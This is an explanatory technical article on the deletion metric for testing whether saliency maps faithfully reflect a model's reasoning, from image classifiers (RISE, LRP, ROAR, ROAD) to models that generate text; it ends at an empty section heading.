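# The deletion metric for saliency faithfulness, from single labels to generated sequences

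## Saliency maps, faithfulness and models that generate text

The deletion metric tests saliency maps, which explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input (each pixel of a photograph, say) mattered to it. A researcher removes parts of the input in order, from highest score to lowest, and records how fast the output degrades. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the metric for image classifiers, where the output can be reduced to one number, the probability of a class such as "goldfish". For speech recognisers, translation systems and chatbots, which write sentences, it is much less obvious what "degrades" should mean.

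### Making a saliency map

A saliency map gives an input with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ a vector of scores $S=[s_1,\dots,s_d]$, where $s_i$ represents the contribution of $x_i$ to a prediction $y$. People usually view the scores as a heat map laid over the input. Petsiuk and colleagues show an example for a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard classifier, also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they guessed that the training data contained few black sheep.

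A feature is a word or a piece of a word in text, and usually a cell of a spectrogram in speech. A spectrogram is a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) sketch a recogniser that uses 80 frequency bands and one column every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech has 8,000 cells.

There are four main ways of getting the scores:

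- Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature.
- Propagation methods start from the output score and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons by fixed rules until all of it sits on the input.
- Perturbation methods mask or alter parts of the input, run the model again and measure the effect (RISE does this with many random masks).
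- Attention weights come for free with transformers, the architecture behind most current language models: the network mixes information from different input positions in certain proportions, and some researchers read those proportions as importance scores.

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), whose own method perturbs spectrograms, say in *SPES* that gradients take little compute but can be unstable, while perturbation is slow but works on any architecture.

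The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what a method substitutes for a feature it treats as absent. A user with two conflicting maps still needs a way to tell which one to believe.

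### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A faithful saliency map would highlight the grass, even though a map that highlights the cow would look more correct to a person. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports results from a commercial image-recognition service that suggest a similar reliance on background. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another cow by the water, the closest label was "mammal".

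Three photographs aren't enough to show that the service used the grass in particular. But the same researchers also trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of pictures from camera locations that appeared in its training data and 41% from new locations in the same region, roughly as one would expect if it relied on the background.

This makes agreement with people a poor test of faithfulness. A common check compares the map with a box that a human has drawn round the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier answers "car" because of the road, this check penalises the map for correctly showing the road. Measuring whether explanations help their users is also a poor test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find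 the content-word highlights more convincing, and so would make better decisions with this system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

### Why remove things?

Researchers can't check a saliency map against a true list of what the model relied on, because nobody has such a list. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but that alone doesn't reveal the reasons for an output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation wouldn't need it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes every measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly.

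They can instead change the input and run the model again. If a map ranks the grass as most important, removing the grass should lower the probability of "cow" more than removing an equally large patch of sky. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two situations that differ only in whether the suspected factor is present. They also count 26 existing explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features. Many maps are therefore based on the same idea as the test, which may favor them somewhat.

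Removal can mislead even in a very simple case. Take a film review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", and a classifier for which either word is enough to make the review positive. A map highlights "superb" alone. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score on the full input $x$, $R$ for the highlighted part, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without it and $x^{R}$ for that part on its own. Two standard measures are then

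$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's output changes a lot when the highlighted part is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the output changes little when only that part is kept. Here both are near zero, so the map passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither measure is simply the correct one, and that a researcher has to justify the choice by what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation.

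Both formulas contain the same $s$, the only number a removal test takes from the model. For a classifier, as Shanklin and colleagues set it up, $s$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, or its logit (the raw value before conversion to a probability). The class stays fixed while the input changes. The deletion metric is the area under the curve of $s$ plotted against the fraction of the input removed.

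### How a model writes a sentence

Translation systems and many speech recognisers consist of two connected networks. An encoder turns the input into a series of internal vectors, and a decoder uses those vectors to generate the output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, so "corrupted" may become "corrupt" plus "ed". These models are autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on the input and on all the tokens already generated. Most chatbots have no separate encoder, but they also generate text token by token.

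At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which commonly holds thousands of them. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for an input $X$:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X).$$

Each token's probability is at most 1, so the product of these probabilities is small for a long sentence even when the model is confident throughout. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. In practice, people add the logarithms instead of multiplying, and often divide the sum by the length so that short outputs don't score higher merely because they are short.

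The formula scores a given sentence, but choosing which sentence to generate requires a separate method. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss a more probable sequence. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a made-up model whose vocabulary is only "yes", "ok" and a stop token. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so greedy search starts with "yes". The best continuation is a second "yes" at 0.4, for a total probability of 0.20. But after "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, so "ok ok" has a higher total probability of 0.28.

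Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping the $k$ best partial outputs at each step instead of one. With $k=2$, it keeps both openings and finds "ok ok". Translation systems generally use a $k$ between 5 and 10. Beam search is still not guaranteed to find the most probable sentence, because that would require checking every possible sentence, and there are far too many.

A model of this kind makes a fresh prediction for every token, so it yields one saliency map per output token. In the method of Fucci and colleagues each of these has two parts, one over the spectrogram and one over the tokens already written. A transcript of fifteen tokens comes with fifteen maps of the sound and fifteen maps of the preceding text. (Averaging the token maps gives a single map for the sentence.)

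The text part can matter a lot. For a closing bracket, the highest-scoring earlier token was often the opening bracket. For "years", the scores on the audio were scattered, which the researchers attribute to the model often relying on a number it had just written.

### Putting a number on a sentence

If the model generates a new sentence after each removal, the researcher needs a measure of that sentence's quality. Speech recognition and translation each have a standard one.

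Speech researchers use the word error rate, or WER. It counts the substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that separate a transcript from a correct reference of $N$ words. A University of Edinburgh lecture, *Introduction to Speech Recognition*, gives the formula as

$$\text{WER}=100\cdot\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

If the reference is "the cow ate the grass" and the transcript is "the cow ate the glass", one of the five words is wrong, so the WER is 20%. A lower WER is better, and Jurafsky and Martin list rates of 1.4% for cleanly recorded audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. WER can exceed 100%. Against the same reference, a model that produces twelve words, none of them right, makes five substitutions and seven insertions, for a WER of 240%. Models sometimes produce long stretches of invented text when they get a damaged input, so Fucci and colleagues cap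 the score at 100.

Translation needs a looser measure, because a good translation may use different words in a different order. BLEU compares the output with one or more human reference translations. Smith (2018), in *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)*, describes it as a weighted average of n-gram precision, which is the share of the output's single words, word pairs and longer runs that also occur in a reference. The usual version uses runs of up to four words, takes the geometric mean of their precisions and penalises outputs that are too short.

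With the same reference, the translation "the cow ate the hay" matches on four of its five words, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word runs. The product of those fractions is 0.2 and its fourth root is about 0.67, which gives a BLEU of 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the wrong word is in the middle instead, as in "the cow chewed the grass", four of the five words still match but no three-word run does, so the score without smoothing is 0. WER is 20% in both cases. BLEU is too unstable to mean much for one short sentence, and people normally compute it over a whole test set.

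For a classifier, the deletion metric plots the probability of the predicted class, but a model that generates text has no single class probability to plot. One option is to score the output with word error rate (WER) or BLEU. Removing the features that matter most to the model should make the output worse, which raises WER and lowers BLEU. Both scores require a human reference, which class probability does not. A researcher could avoid the reference by tracking the probability of the model's original sentence as input is removed, but that curve would not show what the model would actually write.

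## Image classification: where the deletion score was defined

For an image classifier, the deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class, so there is no need to choose between word error rates and sentence probabilities, as there is for generated sequences. Petsiuk and colleagues settled the form of the deletion score in 2018, about three years after other researchers had started damaging parts of images in order of importance to observe the effect.

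### From flipped pixels to the deletion game

The idea began as a check on handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score backwards through the network. They tested the resulting maps on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with pixel values rescaled so that white is −1 and black is 1. They could then remove a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which turns ink into blank paper or blank paper into ink. They flipped the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the network's output for the true digit, averaged over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The output fell sharply, but it fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

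Some of the high-scoring pixels were in the blank background. An "8" is roughly a "3" with its left side closed, so the empty left side of a "3" is evidence that it isn't an "8". Flipping the highest-scoring pixels did turn threes into eights. Bach and colleagues therefore decided not to grade the maps against an outline of the digit, which would have counted every high score in the background as a mistake. They also saw that photographs would be harder, because a pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. A grey box hides a flower but barely changes a grey road or a koala.

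Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs under the name of region perturbation. They ranked small squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them, most relevant first, with random colours. They wanted to call a region relevant only if the score drops when *arbitrary* content replaces it, and they repeated the process ten times to even out the luck of the draw. Their summary number is the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. With $f(x^{(k)})$ for the classifier's score after $k$ regions and $L$ for the number of regions removed, it is

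$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

averaged over all the images. This is just the mean drop in the score, so a high AOPC is good. They removed 100 squares from each image, which is 15.7% of its area, and did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three.

Samek and colleagues also compared every method with a random order of squares. Gradient maps did worse than random on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but with the same classifier they did better than random on a second scene collection, at least for the first squares. The classifier was trained on images from the second collection, and Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients become unreliable on images unlike the training data. All methods were also closer to random on the two scene collections than on photographs of objects, probably because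 a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere. The result of a removal test therefore depends on the images as well as on the maps.

Soon after, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied deletion to text in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*. They took a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics and deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 posts by setting the vector that represents each word to zero. Among posts that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when the words were chosen by LRP score. They then removed the words with the lowest scores for the true topic from posts that the model had misclassified. Accuracy rose with LRP, since its negative scores mark evidence against a topic. It rose less with gradient scores than with random deletion. Gradient scores are squares and can't be negative, so the lowest ones belong to words that have little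 effect for or against the topic.

Arras and colleagues plotted the share of posts classified correctly. This is coarser than a probability, because a post still counts as correct when the probability of its true topic falls from 0.95 to 0.55.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the procedure round. Instead of taking a map and removing pixels in its order, they searched for the smallest removal that destroys the prediction, and used the result as the map. They called this the deletion game. Let $m$ be a mask with a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, $\Phi(x_0;m)$ the image $x_0$ after the deletion, and $f_c$ the score of class $c$. The search looks for

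$$m^*=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

The first term grows with the amount deleted, the second is whatever remains of the class score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, although one would expect the jar of sauce to matter more. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon did lower the score more. (They looked through some of the training pictures for this class and found more spoons than jars.)

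Fong and Vedaldi also compared maps with a test close to the deletion score. They drew the tightest box around the salient part of each map, blurred the inside, and looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their masks needed the smallest boxes on average. Measuring the area under a curve removes the need to choose such targets. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, describes the area as a summary across all thresholds, and attributes the deletion game to Fong and Vedaldi and the area to later work.

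### How RISE makes a map

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) treats the classifier as a black box, using only the image and the output probability, without gradients or weights. It hides random parts of the image many times and records the probability each time. A pixel's saliency is the average probability over the masks that left it visible.

Write $I$ for the image, $M_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $p_i=f(I\odot M_i)$ for the class probability after multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ for the average mask value. The saliency of pixel $\lambda$ is then approximately

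$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{p_1M_1(\lambda)+p_2M_2(\lambda)+\dots+p_NM_N(\lambda)}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}.$$

In a photograph of a goldfish, masks that show the fish get high probabilities and masks that hide it get low ones, so the fish's pixels get high averages. A pixel in an irrelevant corner is visible about equally often in both kinds of mask, so its average is middling rather than zero.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by hiding or keeping each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with equal probability, enlarging the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cropping a 224 by 224 window at a random position. The soft edges avoid sharp artificial contours, and the random position keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same place. Hiding each pixel independently would work badly because scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's output sharply for no good reason, and a 224 by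 224 image has $2^{50176}$ possible masks, far too many to sample well.

They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16, an older classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. That is a lot of computation for one map, and they report that the maps are still sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. Since $f$ can be any single number that a model outputs, they also made a few maps for words in image captions.

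### The deletion curve and its area

The deletion score takes a finished map from any method and works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability $h_0$ of the predicted class.
2. Rank all pixels by their saliency.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero.
4. Run the classifier again and record the new probability $h_i$ of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pixels are left, which takes $n$ rounds.
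6. Plot $h_i$ against the fraction removed, $i/n$, and compute the area under the curve.

The ranking comes from the intact image and stays fixed even when most of the picture is gone, because the map is not recomputed along the way. Here $N$ is a step size, not the number of masks. For example, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, removed 224 pixels at a time from images of 224 by 224, so each curve took 224 rounds.

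A pixel value of zero usually means grey, because the software normally subtracts the average colour of the training data before passing an image to the network. Zero therefore stands for that average, as Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Petsiuk and colleagues write only "AreaUnderCurve" for the last step. The standard way to compute it is the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

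$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}.$$

Both axes run from 0 to 1, so $d$ does too, and one can read it as the average probability of the class during the deletion. A low value means the probability dropped sharply early on.

Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a picture shows a cow, and the picture consists of four patches: grass, cow, fence and sky. Map 1 ranks the patches in that order. Map 2 ranks the cow first, then the sky, the fence and the grass.

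| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Map 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

For map 1, the four trapezoids have average heights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.075 and 0.05. These add up to 0.925, and dividing by four gives a deletion score of 0.23. For map 2, the heights are 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.125, which give a score of 0.52. Map 1 scores clearly better, although most people would prefer map 2 because it highlights the cow. The classifier evidently relies on the grass, because its predicted probability is still 80% after the cow is removed.

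AOPC ranks the two maps the same way, at 0.62 for map 1 and 0.39 for map 2. The two scores must nearly mirror each other, since AOPC averages the drop in the model's output and the deletion score averages the output that is left. In practice, they differ because Samek and colleagues stopped after 15.7% of the image, while the deletion curve covers the whole image and so also depends on how a map ranks pixels that hardly matter.

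Both rows of the table start at 0.9 and end at 0.05 because every ranking starts with the intact picture and ends with the blank one. A map affects only the points in between. If the classifier were only 50% sure of the cow to begin with, an equally good map would probably get a lower area, because the curve would start lower. Deletion scores are therefore comparable between maps for the same images and the same model, but not much beyond that.

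### Only the order counts

The procedure uses the map only in step 2, and only as a ranking. Suppose map 1 gives the four patches scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another map gives them 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. The grass is slightly more important than the cow in the first map, while in the second almost nothing matters except the grass. Both maps still put the patches in the same order, so they have the same curve and the same deletion score of 0.23. Any change to the patch scores that preserves their order, such as doubling them or squaring them (if they are all positive), also leaves the deletion score unchanged. The division by $\mathbb{E}[M]$ in RISE has no effect either, because the average mask value is the same for every pixel.

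Other measures do use the sizes. Shanklin and colleagues discuss one called infidelity, which treats the saliency scores $\phi$ as a forecast. If someone changes the input $x$ by subtracting $I$ (a perturbation here, not an image), the scores predict that the model's output $s$ will drop by $\phi^\top I$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi^\top I-\left[s(x)-s(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right].$$

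If a map predicts changes in the model's output well, doubling all its scores would make its infidelity score much worse but leave its deletion score unchanged, because the order of the regions stays the same. Whether this is a flaw in the deletion score depends on how people use the map. The order may well be enough for someone who only wants to know where to look first. But a heat map's colours also suggest *how much* more one region matters than another, which the deletion score doesn't test.

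The researcher must also decide how to rank negative scores, which LRP gives to pixels that count as evidence against a class. Ranking by signed value puts these pixels last, but ranking by absolute value can put them near the front, and removing them early may raise the class probability. The same map can therefore get two different deletion scores.

### Adding pixels back

The insertion score runs the film in the other direction. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of saliency, and again takes the area under the curve of class probabilities. Here a high area is good, since it means that a few top-ranked pixels were enough to bring the class back. (The published pseudocode takes the first point of this curve from the intact image, which must be a slip for the blurred one. With a couple of hundred steps it would barely change the area.)

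Both scores are useful because a map can do well when its top features are added and badly when they are removed, as with the film review that contained both "superb" and "excellent". The same would happen with a photograph of two goldfish if the map ranked one fish first and the other last.

Deletion and insertion scores also disagree for real maps, usually in the opposite direction. Englebert and colleagues found that two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. They think the good deletion scores are almost automatic, because gradients pick out the pixels that change the output most, which is what deletion measures. In their view, the insertion scores are poor because those pixels don't together form something the network can recognise. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual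 Ball* (2019) reports a similar trade-off within a single method, where blurring the saliency map improved its insertion score but worsened its deletion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues also replace missing pixels differently for the two scores, using a constant value for deletion and a blur for insertion. They chose a blur for insertion because the outline of a region revealed on a plain canvas can itself look like an object. For example, an oval region might pass for a balloon. A blurred canvas has no such sharp edges. It also raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared.

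For deletion, they found that blurring pixels doesn't help. They write that "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", but a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain, so its score would hardly drop. Replacing the pixels with grey works better.

This is a strange aim for a test of what the classifier relied on. Deletion creates the same sharp edges that they avoid in insertion, and when the probability drops, we can't tell from the curve whether the deletion removed the classifier's evidence or produced an image unlike any it had seen. Later critics emphasized this problem, but Fong and Vedaldi had already encountered it. With a constant fill, one of their searches drew unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole in front of it. They used blur as their standard fill and forced their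 masks to be smooth.

The choice of fill has a large effect on the deletion score. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that combines a late layer's activations with gradients, has a deletion score of 0.12 for ResNet50 in the RISE paper. Englebert and colleagues, who filled with blur, report 0.31 for the same method and type of network. They used a random sample of 2,000 images, so the comparison isn't exact. But both groups used blur for insertion, where their scores are close (0.68 and 0.65), so most of the difference in deletion probably comes from the fill.

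### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a sliding window and LIME on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sliding window covers one square of 64 by 64 pixels after another and measures the drop in the class score. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the results. Of the four methods, only Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network.

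| Method | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best value in every column, but its leads in deletion are small. On ResNet50 it beats LIME by 0.0141, which means the class probability was on average 1.4 percentage points lower as pixels were removed. It beats the sliding window, a crude method, by only 0.0345. On VGG16 its lead over LIME is 0.0034, hardly larger than the standard deviation of 0.0025 in RISE's own score over three runs with fresh random masks. Its insertion leads over LIME are larger, at 0.033 on ResNet50 and 0.050 on VGG16.

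It is hard to judge how much a gap of 0.01 matters because the table, unlike Samek and colleagues' evaluation, has no row for a random order of pixels. All four methods may be far better than chance and close to each other, or the whole range of scores may be narrow.

The columns for the two networks aren't comparable either. All four methods get better deletion scores on VGG16 than on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50 and find this intuitive because it is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. Wagner and colleagues also got better deletion scores on VGG16 with their own method and offer a likely explanation: ResNet50 gives higher probabilities on average, so the area under its curves is larger.

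RISE may lead partly because more effort went into it. It used 8,000 masked images per map on ResNet50, while LIME used 1,000 samples, the setting in its published code. Methods in this literature also fairly often win the tests their inventors run. LRP came first in experiments by Samek and colleagues and by Arras and colleagues, and both papers share authors with the paper that introduced LRP. Fong and Vedaldi's masks needed the smallest boxes in their own test, and RISE won in the RISE paper. This doesn't make the results wrong, but people tend to know the best settings for their own method.

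Petsiuk and colleagues included one comparison with human judgement, the pointing game, which counts how often the most salient pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. On VGG16, RISE beat all the other methods, scoring 87% against 80% for the next best on one collection of photographs. On ResNet50, it came third on both collections, behind CAM (the predecessor of Grad-CAM) and one other method. The compared methods and images differ from those in the ImageNet table, so the two rankings don't contradict each other.

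The deletion record stood for about a year. In 2019 Wagner and colleagues reproduced the table's deletion columns and added their own method, FGVis, which scored 0.0644 on ResNet50 and 0.0636 on VGG16. Its lead over RISE on ResNet50 is larger than the gap between RISE and the sliding window. They attributed this lead to fine detail, since FGVis can single out individual pixels, such as those along an object's edges, while RISE works with soft blobs. But FGVis also makes its maps by playing Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game with a zero fill. It searches directly for a small set of pixels whose removal lowers the class probability, which is very nearly what the deletion score rewards, so it would be expected to score low even if its maps were no better as explanations.

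## Tests of the deletion score on classifiers

A low deletion score doesn't necessarily mean that a saliency map found what the classifier relied on. If the classifier was trained on whole photographs, its probability for "cow" may collapse when half the pixels are grey just because the picture is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet50 classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs with the same kind of damage, reached 63.53%.

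The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to recognise most of the photographs. Training a network on images with greyed-out pixels recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the grey.

A comparison between maps can be unfair even when the same number of pixels is missing, because the damage also depends on the pattern those pixels form. Fong and Vedaldi found this when their search produced unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole.

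### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built the retraining into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each method of making maps, it works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A steep fall is good.

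They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that drops negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. The same three had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes their variance.

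However, the maps explain the original network, not the retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on generating baselines for saliency maps, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

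The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR show how much this matters. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0.$$

Here $z$ determines the label $y$, $\eta$ is a noise value shared by all the features, $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of separate noise for each feature, and $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of weights. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so the other twelve features contain no information about the label on their own. A ranking that puts those twelve first is supposed to be the worst possible. When Hooker and colleagues removed features in that order from a linear model, its accuracy fell quickly without retraining but stayed high with retraining until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

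But the ordinary deletion test may have been right to show a drop. The shared noise $\eta$ is much larger than the signal, and a linear model can use the twelve "useless" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. A well-fitted model would therefore give the twelve features weight, and removing them would take away something it uses. ROAR seems better for finding out which features predict the label, but faithfulness is about what one particular model does.

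Retraining also creates a problem that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call class information leakage (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted area leaves a blank patch on the same side. A retrained network can learn to infer the answer from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

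Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ for the image after removal and filling. Let $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ be mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split what the altered image reveals about the class into three terms:

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The first term is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third would cancel the second if the mask were hard to recognise in the filled image, but it is zero when the fill shows exactly which pixels are missing, as uniform grey does. This may help explain why gradient maps did worse than random in ROAR, since the shape of a random mask contains no information about the class.

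Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which blurs the outline of the mask. With this fill, they got similar results with and without retraining, so they dropped the retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%. The rankings of saliency methods also became more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

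### The fill, the step and the size of the scores

In the previous section, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.12 with a grey fill and 0.31 with blur, but the two scores came from different groups. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) varied only the fill. Their classifier sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them by attention. This allows a cleaner kind of removal called attention masking, which excludes a patch from the computation entirely and so needs no fill.

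| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The scores are deletion areas, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black, all four rows are within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats random by almost 0.1. The "black" and "white" values are extremes outside the range of any test scan, and they apparently disrupt the classifier so much that the order of removal hardly matters.

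A fill is of little use if real and random maps score alike under it, but a wider gap from random doesn't prove that attention masking measures faithfulness more accurately. The study is small, with 116 test scans, and its classifier was right on only 57% of them.

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) applied deletion and insertion to 100 bird photographs and plotted ResNet50's internal representations of the altered images in two dimensions, along with its representations of 500 intact photographs. With 40% of an image masked, its representation was already far from those of intact images. Blurred images seemed to stay somewhat closer. The plot supports the claim that masked images are out of distribution for the network, but it can't show how much this distorts the probabilities. The researchers also didn't compare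 different fills or step sizes.

Large steps hide differences between maps, as in the four-patch cow picture from the previous section. Removing one patch at a time gave scores of 0.23 for map 1 and 0.52 for map 2. If we remove two at a time, the curve for map 1 has only the points 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and its score rises to 0.29, while map 2's rises to 0.54. If we remove all four at once, both maps get 0.475, since every map has the same first and last points. This is hardly a concern with 224 steps per image, but it matters more for Poolpol and colleagues, who recorded the probability only after every 5% of the image, and for sentences, which may have only a dozen words to remove.

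The score ignores the sizes of the saliency values, so Gomez and colleagues propose to complement it with *deletion correlation*, the correlation between each region's saliency and the drop in the class score when that region is deleted. Among six kinds of saliency maps for ResNet50, RISE had the highest correlation, at 0.57, but only the fourth-best deletion area.

This measure has its own weakness, because each drop depends on which words have already been removed. In the review that contained both "superb" and "excellent", removing one of them doesn't change the classifier's output, and the whole drop comes when the other is removed too. A map that correctly gives both words the same score would therefore look badly calibrated.

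### When the metrics disagree

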